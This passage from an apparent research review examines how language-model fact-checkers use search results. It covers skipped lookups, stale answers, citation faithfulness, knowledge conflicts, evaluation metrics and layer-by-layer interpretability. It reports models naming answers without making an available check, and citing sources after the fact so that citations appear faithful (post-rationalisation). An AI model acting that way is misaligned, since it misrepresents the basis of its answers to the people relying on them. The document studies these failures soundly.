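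Luna's results suggest that snippets are sometimes enough. Luna opened far fewer pages in live search than in frozen search, yet it judged more claims correctly (97.5% versus 89.6%). This shows that a model can skip most pages and still do well. It doesn't show that reading less is harmless, because live search returned about 23 results at a time instead of ten, and the two tests differed in other ways.

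Walters and colleagues also varied the model's access to the page in an experiment with 50 athletes who had changed clubs. They asked whether each athlete still played for the old club. Some prompts came with no evidence, some with the search menu, and some with the player's Wikipedia page already included. The table shows how often each model wrongly accepted the claim. The totals vary because the models sometimes returned nothing.

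| What the model had | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search menu | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma-4-31b opened no page in any of its 14 failures with the menu of ten results, and it made no mistakes when given the right page in the prompt. Because the claims were the same, this is much better evidence of a causal effect than the pooled figures. But it doesn't isolate the effect of opening the page, because putting the page in the prompt also removed the other nine results, some of which probably named the old club, and meant the model didn't have to search. A cleaner test would keep the menu and force the model to open the right page.

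All 50 claims were false, but a habit of rejecting claims can't explain gemma-4-31b's result, since it accepted half of them when it had no evidence. Qwen3-8b is a stranger case. It accepted one claim in 50 without evidence and 16 in 49 with search, so search made it worse on these claims. Memory alone is a poor explanation for that. More likely, old reports in the search results gave it a reason to accept claims that it would otherwise have rejected or left undecided. It also accepted eight claims with the correct page in the prompt, so for this model access to the page was only part of the problem. (The researchers also examined what happens inside three of the models when a page contradicts an outdated claim.)

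Another possible cause is that the model loses track of the question, which comes before everything retrieved in a search loop, including page text in blocks of up to 40,000 characters. The researchers reran 157 failed fact-sheet checks, repeating the full prompt after each page the model opened, and 41 (26.1%) came out correct. The rate varied from 1 of 22 for gemma-4-31b to 4 of 7 for the same model with reasoning. Repeating the prompt can't help a model that opens no page, which may be why gemma-4-31b gained so little. The rerun included only failures, so it doesn't show whether the repetition would have made any correct answers wrong, and a few of the 41 might have come out correct on a second attempt without it.

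### Skipping a check that would settle the matter

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) studied a simpler version of the same behaviour, in which the model can see that information is missing. Each task shows a table of five candidates and asks whether exactly one qualifies. One field that could change the answer is marked as not supplied. The instructions say that a missing value is unknown, not false, and allow one tool call to look it up.

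Qwen3-32B, an open model, usually made the tool call, but in 33 of 512 responses (6.4%) it skipped the call and named a winner anyway. In one case, it wrote that the missing value might qualify a second candidate, then ruled that candidate out because nothing confirmed the value. LLMpedia's rule for unmentioned claims guards against the same mistake.

Bronder then returned to the point where each of the 33 answers had appeared and continued the conversation in three ways. The tool's responses differed by one character, a code explained in the prompt.

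- When the response showed that the named candidate was not the only one to qualify, the model withdrew its answer in 33 of 33 cases.
- When the response supported the answer, the model kept it in 33 of 33 cases.
- When the response contained no information, the model changed its answer in 0 of 33 cases.

This intervention isolates its cause better than the Wikipedia experiment does. An extra conversation turn made no difference, so the information itself must have changed the answers. The model could use the evidence but had not requested it. With only 33 cases, the true correction rate could be somewhat lower than 100%, though Bronder's statistical lower bound is 91%.

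In an earlier experiment with 64 tasks, Bronder had a program detect unsupported answers and make the missing call. The program tried every permitted value in the empty field and treated the model's answer as unsupported if the right answer depended on the value. It caught 21 unsupported answers, 11 of which were right by luck. After seeing the evidence, the model corrected the ten wrong answers and kept the other 11, which raised the number of correct answers from 54 to all 64. The method needs a short list of possible values, which a table can provide but a claim about a politician usually can't.

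These results come from small artificial puzzles, and the failure rate varied from about a third in the 64-task experiment to 6.4% in the one with 512 responses. Of the 31 prompts that produced a failure in the larger experiment, 29 did so in only one of two attempts. Bronder tested only whether a model would withdraw a definite answer, not whether evidence would lead it to give one after abstaining.

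Gemma 4 31B made the call in all 512 of its responses, so there were no failures to correct. This is surprising because Walters and colleagues' versions of gemma-4-31b opened no page in more than half of their answers. The set-ups differ in many ways, including the prompts and the exact model version. One plausible reason for the different results is that Bronder's table shows that something is missing, whereas a snippet that names a club looks like an answer. If so, a model may be good at filling gaps it has been told about but much worse at noticing that a snippet may be out of date.

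### Correct citations and faithful citations

Readers can catch some of these failures by following the links, depending on what is wrong with the citation. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. They call it *faithful* if the document was also among those the model retrieved and had a causal influence on the statement.

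Wallat and colleagues use the example question "What is the capital of Germany?" Suppose a model retrieves one document that gives Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model bases its answer on the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If it instead answers from its training and then looks for a document to match, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalisation*. The output doesn't reveal this, because the answer and the link are the same in both cases. A model that matches carelessly may also cite the wrong document, such as the nightlife one, because it contains the word "Berlin".

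Some systems write the answer first and then run a separate search for sources. Their citations can't be faithful, because the sources could not have influenced the answer.

Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised. Walters and colleagues point out that this figure comes from one open model and from documents the experimenters had altered, so readers often cannot safely generalise from it.

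Walters and colleagues call a citation "unfaithful" only when the cited page contradicts the answer, so their rates of 1.0% to 9.4% in frozen search can't be compared with the 57%. Their measure leaves out every citation that agrees with an answer the model had already settled on, and cases in which an old page supports an old answer, as PayPal's article appears to have done for Luna. But a person can check this narrower measure by reading the page, and the researchers had a human confirm every case.

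Citations that contradict the answer mostly accompany stale answers. On open questions that asked for sources, 27 of 33 citations contradicted the answer when it was stale, but only 6 of 694 did when it was current. In the stale cases, the model usually linked to a page that had the correct information, so a reader who followed the link would find the mistake. Following the link does not reveal post-rationalised citations, because the page supports the answer. Detecting those requires an experiment like that of Deng and colleagues, who deleted the cited sentences.

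### Chatbots in public use

Journalists were testing the citations of search chatbots well before these studies. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* described a test of eight tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Grok-2, with 1,600 queries. Each query gave an extract from a news article and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. The testers chose extracts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined, and they invented links or cited copies of the article on other sites. Later that year, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reported serious sourcing problems in a third of more than 3,000 answers. Companies have since replaced many of these models, so the figures are mainly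 of historical interest.

A more recent test found far fewer errors and a different main cause. Suzgun and Zou asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News reports in February 2026 for Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). The best three, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered more than 93% correctly. The researchers used language models to sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. The chatbot had failed to find relevant content in 38.8% of them, and had answered from a different source on the same topic in another 32.7%. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that put the share at 10% to 12%.

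When a chatbot retrieved a correct source, it almost always answered correctly. This contrasts with the failures that Walters and colleagues describe, but the two studies tested different things. A model hasn't been trained on that morning's events, so it has no outdated answer to give instead. Multiple-choice questions also make it easier to use a source, and accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to write their own answers. The mariners example would even pass the grounding standard, because the answer followed from the page the chatbot found.

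Fact-checking is harder when a false claim has just started to spread and nobody has yet published a correction. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested this from February 2026 by asking chatbots about claims just before it published its own articles on them, and again afterwards. It used three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5. In an analysis published in August, it reported 39 major errors over five months. For instance, most of the models said an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window was real. The analysis doesn't give the total number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate.

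The published corrections helped in some cases and not in others:

- After Full Fact published its article on the Ryanair picture, all the models that had been wrong about it gave the right answer.
- Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they correctly rejected a fake image of burning ambulances and a false story about the commentator Katie Hopkins.
- Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to identify a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called it real.
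- Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to say that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.
- Grok withdrew a false statement about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and then claimed that he was not the mayor.

The citations suggest that some models found the corrections and used them. The remaining errors are harder to explain, because the published answers don't show what each model retrieved. A model may never have found the article, may have seen only a snippet, or may have read the article and kept its earlier answer. Only in the last two cases would it have failed to use evidence that the search supplied. A record of each search and each opened page, like the one Walters and colleagues kept, would show which of these happened.

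The companies objected to the method. OpenAI said that Full Fact's use of the API was not the typical ChatGPT experience, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images and videos themselves. The second objection matters a good deal for claims about pictures. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when there were already corrections to find, so the result is weak evidence of how the website would have answered at first.

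Full Fact has since begun testing models more regularly. Its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a plan to ask leading models the same questions every day and score whether the answers are accurate, current, consistent, open about their sources and balanced on civic matters. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results, which cover 22 questions over ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, missed a change in a policy or figure, or presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. These errors resemble the PayPal error but involve everyday questions, and they can affect people trying to find out what they are entitled to.

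## When the evidence contradicts what the model remembers

A knowledge conflict occurs when a passage contradicts what the model remembers. The verifier should follow the passage if it is judging by the grounding standard, but the truth standard requires it to follow whichever source is right, and it usually can't check directly which one that is.

### How researchers create a conflict

The easiest way to make a passage contradict what a model remembers is to replace the answer in it. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaced every mention of that answer in the accompanying passage. For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". The rest of the passage still fits the original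 answer, so the result can look odd. In the samples they graded, the answer was grammatical in 84% of passages where it had been swapped for a random one of the same type, compared with 98% of the original passages.

A second method is to have a language model write a whole new passage that argues for the wrong answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used fluent passages of this kind, which contain nothing left over from the true version.

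In the third method, researchers supply accurate reports of events from after the model's training cutoff, so they don't need to falsify anything. The passage is right and the model's memory is outdated, whereas in the other two methods the memory is usually right. A verifier that always followed the passage would therefore do badly on the first two tests and perfectly on the third, at least under the truth standard. New events don't always create a conflict, because a model may remember nothing relevant and guess.

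### An early disagreement

Longpre and colleagues trained T5, a text generator from before the chatbot era, to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They kept the questions that it answered correctly from the original passage and then gave it the altered one. Their main measure is the memorization ratio:

M = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the model gives the original answer, and *p*ₛ is the share in which it gives the substitute. A model trained on Natural Questions, a set of general questions, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. One trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. The ratio rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

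These are the highest rates, and they come from questions that were in the model's training data or resembled those that were. The ratio also leaves out answers that match neither version. The Natural Questions model rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, which means many of its failures matched neither version. In those cases, the swap seems to have disrupted the model's answering rather than caused it to answer from memory.

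Xie and colleagues found nearly the opposite with large language models from 2023. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that, given a single fluent passage, the models adopted its answer about 96% of the time. When the prompt contained passages on both sides, the models tended to follow the ones that agreed with their memory.

### Better passages and more of them

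Jeripity Venkata attributes the disagreement to the quality of the evidence, arguing that a swapped name leaves clues that something is wrong, while a fluent passage doesn't. That is plausible, but the two studies also used very different models, and Jeripity Venkata's own experiments don't vary the quality of the passage.

In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, none larger than 32 billion parameters. They first gave each model one false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and asked for the capital. They then replaced the sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points.

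But coherence may not be the whole reason. Putting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the single false sentence and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B gave the false answer from 29% to 93%. In several Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the same paragraph lowered that rate, by up to 39 percentage points. So a longer prompt can change the answer by itself, and the direction of the change differs between models.

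The number of passages also affects how often a model falls back on memory. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment in which a system that read 50 to 100 passages did so in fewer than 3.6% of cases. Longpre and colleagues gave T5 only one passage. A model that reads dozens of passages with the same answer has much more text contradicting its memory, although the passages can agree and still be wrong.

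### What the model is asked to do

Another explanation is that the studies used different tasks. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested the same conflicts in five tasks. The model had to copy a sentence from the passage, answer only from the passage, answer only from its own knowledge, report both views, or answer from two passages that disagreed. The contradictions also varied in plausibility. If a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder thrown out by an asteroid, a plausible passage would attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party.

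Conflict between the passage and the model's memory had little effect on copying but lowered performance on the other tasks, including both that named a single source to use. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, it relied too much on the passage. It was right 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. When it had to use only the passage, it relied on the passage too little, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower on implausible contradictions than on passages that agreed with its memory.

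The 33.7% is easy to misread because the questions came from datasets with more than one acceptable answer, so the plausible alternative was often a real position that some source supports. GPT-5.2 failed to follow the instruction, but it didn't necessarily accept a falsehood.

Jeripity Venkata's results show a much clearer effect of instructions. The experiment paired short factual questions, mostly about films and books, with a one-sentence "document" that gave a false answer. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model repeated that false answer. The first two columns of results cover 450 questions and the last two cover 100.

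| Model | False sentence, then question | Model answers first, then sees the sentence | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

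Changing the instruction shifted the rate by 29 to 94 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 evidently could resist the false sentence but didn't by default. DeepSeek V3's 53.4% is less impressive than it looks because about a quarter of its replies in that condition gave neither answer.

In many of these cases, the false sentence replaced a wrong guess rather than a correct memory. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62.0% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 only 39.6%. But being right beforehand made almost no difference for GPT-5.5. In a version of the test that repeated the model's earlier answer in the same message, it adopted the false answer in 98.2% of cases where it had been right and 98.3% where it had been wrong.

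A fact-checking prompt should state which standard applies. "Is this claim true?" and "Do these passages support this claim?" can require different verdicts, and a test that doesn't specify which one it means partly measures how the model interprets the question. Small changes in wording can also have a large effect. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory changed by 95 points between a question-and-answer format and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of".

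Language models don't always follow clear instructions, even when they only have to compare two texts. Sun, Bai and Dredze had GPT-4o judge whether answers matched a reference answer. One question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The answer being judged agreed but repeated dangerous advice from the supplied passage, such as applying motor oil to the tooth. GPT-4o marked it wrong because of the advice. Across 50 examples, its agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two humans agreed at 0.90. The sample is small, but the problem could affect any evaluation of fact-checkers that uses a language model as the judge.

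### Recording the prior verdict first

Most of these experiments report a single overall rate at which models follow the passage, but whether following it is good or bad depends on whether the model was right to begin with. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation) that separates results by whether the model was initially right.

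PAVE first gives the verifier each claim several times without evidence. If all the prior verdicts are the same, the verifier counts as confident about that claim, and otherwise as uncertain. The researchers also compare the verdicts with the correct label. This gives four states:

- confident and correct
- confident but wrong
- uncertain but correct
- uncertain and wrong

If a model supports the claim that Queen formed in London in every run, for example, it is confident and correct. The researchers then supply evidence that opposes the prior verdict. A correct verdict meets counterfactual evidence, like the sentence that moves Queen to Sydney, and a wrong one meets gold evidence. Two rates describe the outcome:

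- The *correction rate* (CR) is the share of wrong prior verdicts that become correct with gold evidence.
- The *persistence rate* (PR) is the share of correct prior verdicts that stay correct with counterfactual evidence.

The summary score subtracts the rate of harmful changes from the rate of useful ones:

Margin = CR − (1 − PR) = CR + PR − 1

A verifier has a Margin of 0 if it always follows the evidence (CR of 1, PR of 0) or never changes its verdict (CR of 0, PR of 1). To score above zero, it has to respond more to true evidence when it is wrong than to false evidence when it is right. This is a demanding version of the truth standard, whereas under the grounding standard, keeping a correct verdict against false evidence would be a fault.

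Sun, Shang and colleagues tested seven models on claims from PolitiFact, Snopes and Quantemp, a set of claims about numbers. Deepseek-v3 had the highest Margin, +0.235, and Llama3-8B the lowest, −0.661. Each figure is actually the sum of two Margins, one for confident verdicts and one for uncertain ones:

| Model | Prior verdicts | PR | CR | CR + PR − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-v3 | Confident | 71.70% | 40.75% | +0.1245 |
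| Deepseek-v3 | Uncertain | 44.05% | 66.99% | +0.1104 |
| Llama3-8B | Confident | 29.95% | 30.80% | −0.3925 |
| Llama3-8B | Uncertain | 33.00% | 40.16% | −0.2684 |

The reported score adds the scores for the two states, giving 0.1245 + 0.1104 = 0.2349 for Deepseek-v3 and −0.3925 − 0.2684 = −0.6609 for Llama3-8B. It can therefore range from −2 to +2, although the formula suggests a range of −1 to +1. It also gives both states equal weight, even though Deepseek-v3 was uncertain on only 7% of the claims. Applying the formula once to all the verdicts gives +0.137 for Deepseek-v3 and −0.356 for Llama3-8B. The gap between the models is still large, but Deepseek-v3's advantage over a verifier that always follows the evidence is smaller than +0.235 suggests.

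Counterfactual evidence changed about 70% of Llama3-8B's correct verdicts, but gold evidence changed only about a third of its wrong ones. Neither a tendency to keep its original verdict nor a tendency to follow the evidence would explain both results. The model may instead tend to answer "supported" after reading any evidence. Most of the models' confident, correct verdicts were "refuted", so this tendency would make many of them wrong. It would also stop the model from correcting its verdicts on false claims it had judged "supported".

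The passages may also have contributed. The accurate evidence for one claim, about the national debt under Barack Obama, is a string of broken search snippets, which a verifier could reasonably find unconvincing. GPT-4o wrote the counterfactual evidence, and some of it doesn't work as intended. One example changes American strikes on Yemen in March 2025 to strikes on Oman in March 2026, which doesn't contradict a claim about Yemen. Human reviewers judged that 88 of 100 altered passages gave the intended misleading signal.

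The profile seems to depend partly on the dataset. In a further test on 3,000 health claims with labels such as true, false and unproven, Llama3-8B's PR for confident verdicts was almost unchanged at 30.71%, but its CR rose from 30.80% to 73.59%. Its Margin, again summed over both states, was about −0.007. Someone choosing a verifier should therefore measure these rates on the kind of claim and evidence it will handle.

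Larger models did better within one family. Llama3-70B had a Margin of 0.50, while the 1B, 3B and 8B versions were all below zero. At first sight this conflicts with Longpre and colleagues, and with Fouilhé and colleagues, who both found that larger models generally rely more on memory. But a larger model also has more correct memories to keep, and PAVE gives credit for keeping those. (Sun, Shang and colleagues also use the consistency of repeated answers to decide when a verifier should ignore its evidence.)

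### Testing with events after the training cutoff

The second part of PAVE uses news from 2024 and 2025. The researchers took claims from Wikipedia's current events pages and kept those that were new to every model and that a model judged wrongly without evidence. They then supplied the gold evidence and measured the correction rate. Persistence doesn't apply here because all the prior verdicts were wrong.

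The table sets these results beside the Margin from the first part. Both columns combine confident and uncertain verdicts, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Margin on fact-checked claims | Correction rate on new events |
|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-v3 | +0.137 | 57.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | +0.072 | 26.4% |
| Phi-4 | +0.024 | 24.5% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.111 | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.172 | 88.5% |
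| GPT-4o-mini | −0.331 | 56.0% |
| Llama3-8B | −0.356 | 97.3% |

Llama3-8B ranks last in one column and first in the other. Sun, Shang and colleagues describe Llama3-8B and Qwen3-32B as receptive to new information but resistant to evidence that contradicts their stored knowledge, and Gemini-2.5-flash and Phi-4 as cautious about unfamiliar claims.

The experiment can't establish either description, because all 3,995 new claims are true. A program that answered "supported" whenever it received a passage would correct 100% of its errors without reading the passage. Such a habit would produce a result like Llama3-8B's 97.3%, and would also help explain its poor results on fact-checked claims. Gemini-2.5-flash and Phi-4 may instead lean toward "refuted". The overall comparison has the same flaw, so it is weak evidence that models learn new facts more easily than they correct old mistakes.

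Adding false claims as controls would fix this. For each event, the researchers could change the place or the number in the claim and leave the accurate report alone. A verifier that uses the report should label the original claim supported and the altered one refuted. VitaminC's pairs work on the same principle.

A model may also have relevant information about events after its knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o-mini supported a claim that Everton would play their last match at Goodison Park on 18 May 2025, although it gave its knowledge cutoff as October 2023. It had information about the planned stadium move and when the season normally ends. Sun, Shang and colleagues excluded correct guesses like this from the main results.

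### Which facts resist correction

Confident mistakes seem to be harder to correct than uncertain ones. In the first part of PAVE, all seven models had a lower correction rate when they were confident, although the difference for Mistral-7B was less than one percentage point. GPT-4o-mini corrected 24.73% of its confident errors and 57.59% of its uncertain ones. Some of this difference would appear even without evidence, because an uncertain model gives different verdicts in different runs, so some of its errors would disappear on another attempt. Running each claim again without evidence would show how many errors disappear this way.

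In most models, false evidence is also less likely to override well-known facts. Jeripity Venkata measured fame by visits to Wikipedia pages and had each model answer before it saw the false sentence. GPT-5.5 then adopted the false answer for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of the best known. For Llama 4 Maverick the rates were 84.6% and 53.8%, while the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly varied with fame. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated how often each name appeared in the training data and found a clear frequency effect in 17 of their 31 models, but none in Qwen3-32B, the largest they tested. They suggest that models trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly, which would make fame a poor predictor of which facts newer models retain when given false evidence. Their frequency estimates may also be wrong.

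Facts that change over time are a harder case, and they matter because they are a main reason for adding search to a language model. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *DYNAMICQA* that changing and disputed facts were harder to update with a passage than stable ones. They attribute this to conflicts in the model's memory, which arise because the training data contain several versions of such facts. Augenstein calls the result counter-intuitive because it means that a passage more easily overrides a model's memory of facts that never change. The MULAN study reached the opposite conclusion.

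Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, reran both studies and then exchanged their methods. DYNAMICQA's measure, the coherent persuasion score, compares the answers that a model gives with and without a passage. It groups answers with the same meaning and calculates how far the probabilities shift between the two sets. A higher score means a larger shift. With this one measure, the two datasets still gave opposite results:

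| Model | DYNAMICQA, stable facts | DYNAMICQA, changing facts | MULAN, stable facts | MULAN, changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 6.856 | 6.612 | 5.952 | 7.121 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 5.843 | 5.656 | 4.310 | 5.944 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 3.936 | 3.381 | 4.386 | 4.903 |

So the disagreement comes at least partly from the choice of facts. DYNAMICQA counted a fact as changing if Wikipedia editors had often edited it, but frequent edits don't mean that the fact changed. Its questions include who directed a given film, which normally has one permanent answer. MULAN used relations that have different answers at different times, so it is better evidence about facts that change, and its result is encouraging for search-based systems. Still, the models in the table are small and old, and when Dey and colleagues applied MULAN's own measure to DYNAMICQA, the results were mixed.

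### How often conflicts arise in real searches

The main objection to this research is that its conflicts are artificial. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRUID, a dataset built to show what verifiers face in practice. It has 5,490 claim-passage pairs, drawn from 1,329 real claims that human fact-checkers had assessed. For each claim, one passage is the fact-checker's summary and up to four come from Google and Bing. Two annotators judged whether each passage was relevant and whether it supported the claim, refuted it or was not enough to settle it.

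About half of the automatically retrieved passages took no clear stance or were insufficient. Artificial datasets usually leave out such passages because their creators write every passage to support or contradict something.

Conflicts were also less common in DRUID. Hagström and colleagues counted a conflict whenever a passage's stance opposed the model's prior verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with 58.09% of the supporting passages in DRUID, compared with 97.41% of the supporting passages in CounterFact, an artificial dataset, and 71.16% of the refuting passages in ConflictQA, the dataset from Xie and colleagues. Hagström and colleagues describe conflicts as rare in retrieved text, but 58% is not rare. That figure excludes passages without a clear stance, however, and some of the prior verdicts may have been guesses rather than memories.

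To measure how far a passage moves a model, the researchers define a score called ACU, for accumulated context usage. The model can answer True, False or None. Let *P*(*t*) be the probability of answer *t* without the passage and *P*ₑ(*t*) its probability with the passage. The first step is to express the change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

- If the probability rises or stays the same: Δ(*t*) = (*P*ₑ(*t*) − *P*(*t*)) / (1 − *P*(*t*))
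- If it falls: Δ(*t*) = (*P*ₑ(*t*) − *P*(*t*)) / *P*(*t*)

The score is then the average over the three answers:

ACU = ⅓ × [*D*(True) Δ(True) + *D*(False) Δ(False) + *D*(None) Δ(None)]

*D* is +1 for the answer that matches the passage's stance and −1 for the other two. ACU ranges from −1 to +1, and a negative score means the model moved away from the passage.

Suppose a passage refutes the claim, and adding it lowers a model's probability for True from 0.6 to 0.3, raises False from 0.3 to 0.6 and leaves None at 0.1. Then Δ(False) = 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, Δ(True) = −0.3/0.6 = −0.5 and Δ(None) = 0, so ACU = (0.43 + 0.5)/3 = 0.31.

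Unlike the coherent persuasion score, ACU measures whether the model moved in the right direction. But the rescaling can exaggerate small changes. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 gives the same Δ as a rise from 0 to 0.5, although only the second is likely to change a verdict.

Hagström and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. On the artificial datasets, refuting passages often produced negative scores, as if the models held more firmly to the claim after reading the evidence. On DRUID this rarely happened, and the models also moved less toward supporting passages than on the artificial datasets. ConflictQA may favour its supporting passages because Llama 2 7B generated the claims and ChatGPT wrote some of the evidence, so the text resembles what a language model would produce. Augenstein describes later work on claim verification with similar results, in which conflicts often pushed models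 toward the passage rather than toward memory.

Because of this objection, neither T5's 75% nor Llama3-8B's Margin can be read as an estimate of how often a deployed fact-checker will ignore or wrongly accept evidence. DRUID isn't a complete substitute, though, since its main results come from two fairly small models. ACU also rises when a model moves toward a passage, even if the passage is false, so the results can't show whether a verifier would keep a correct verdict when a search returns a hoax.

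Comparisons that hold the question and passage fixed are less affected by the use of artificial evidence. When Jeripity Venkata kept the same artificial sentence and changed only the instruction, the behavior of all five models changed greatly. The effect might be smaller with real documents, but it is hard to see why it would vanish. A test with real pages also supports the finding that models differ. In Walters and colleagues' test on athletes, gemma-4-31b made no mistakes with the current Wikipedia page in the prompt, while qwen3-8b still made several.

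The two-label design of PAVE's main test is harder to defend. The test excludes claims on which the model abstained before seeing evidence, and it allows only "supported" or "refuted" as verdicts. Under the grounding standard, neither verdict would be right for about half of the passages that DRUID's searches returned.

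## What happens inside the model when memory and evidence compete

In the tests described so far, researchers infer the cause of a verdict from the verdict itself. If they have the model's weights, they can also look for the cause in its internal calculations. This limits them to open models, and the internal measurements described here all come from models with at most 32 billion parameters. Most involve short factual questions, such as what the capital of a country is. Only Deng and colleagues studied claim checking.

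A language model splits its input into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers, its *hidden state*. The hidden states pass through a stack of *layers*, and each layer adds something to them. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, write the state of token *i* after layer ℓ as:

*x*ᵢ(ℓ) = *x*ᵢ(ℓ−1) + *a*ᵢ(ℓ) + *m*ᵢ(ℓ)

The term *a* comes from *attention heads*, which bring in information from other tokens. The term *m* comes from a feed-forward block, which processes one token at a time and can store facts. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

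### Reading a provisional answer from each layer

The *logit lens* applies that last conversion to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which token the model would favour if it stopped there. Fouilhé and colleagues used it on their 31 models, with prompts that gave a false capital and then asked for the real one. In every model family, the false and remembered answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. Earlier layers may still matter, because the lens detects an answer only once it is in a form that the final conversion can decode.

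Walters and colleagues applied the lens to players who had changed clubs, using gpt-oss-20b, gemma-4-31b and qwen3-8b. The test of the winger Anthony Gordon went as follows:

1. The first prompt contained a short fact sheet and asked which club Gordon plays for. One line of the sheet named his old club, Newcastle United.
2. The second prompt was the same but added his current Wikipedia page, which names Barcelona.
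3. Both prompts ended with "Anthony Gordon plays for". At that point the researchers read the scores of both clubs at every layer.
4. They subtracted each club's score without the page from its score with the page.

Qwen3-8b answered Barcelona. At layer 35, one of its last, the page had raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96.

When qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b failed, the new club usually ranked above the old one early in the upper layers, and the old club overtook it at the end. When gemma-4-31b failed, the old club rose first and stayed ahead. The table gives the average change in score over the upper third of the layers and each club's median rank among all tokens at the second-to-last layer. Scores can be compared only within a model.

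| Model | Club in the answer | Cases | Change in new club's score | Change in old club's score | Rank of new club | Rank of old club |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | New | 62 | +19.03 | −21.19 | 1 | Over 3,000 |
| gemma-4-31b | Old | 9 | +5.67 | −0.48 | 69 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | New | 23 | +2.34 | −2.39 | 1 | 47 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Old | 34 | +0.92 | −0.81 | 134 | 50 |
| qwen3-8b | New | 40 | +9.46 | −7.39 | 1 | 9 |
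| qwen3-8b | Old | 13 | +3.42 | −2.41 | 11 | 2 |

The page raised the new club's score even when the model answered with the old club, so the model had not ignored the page. Walters and colleagues conclude that the page promoted the new answer but suppressed the old one too little. That describes gemma-4-31b well, since suppression almost vanished in its failures. In the other two models, promotion and suppression were both only 33% to 39% as large in failures as in successes, so weak promotion seems equally responsible. A second readout, the Jacobian lens, shows a larger loss of suppression in all three models, but it is numerically unstable.

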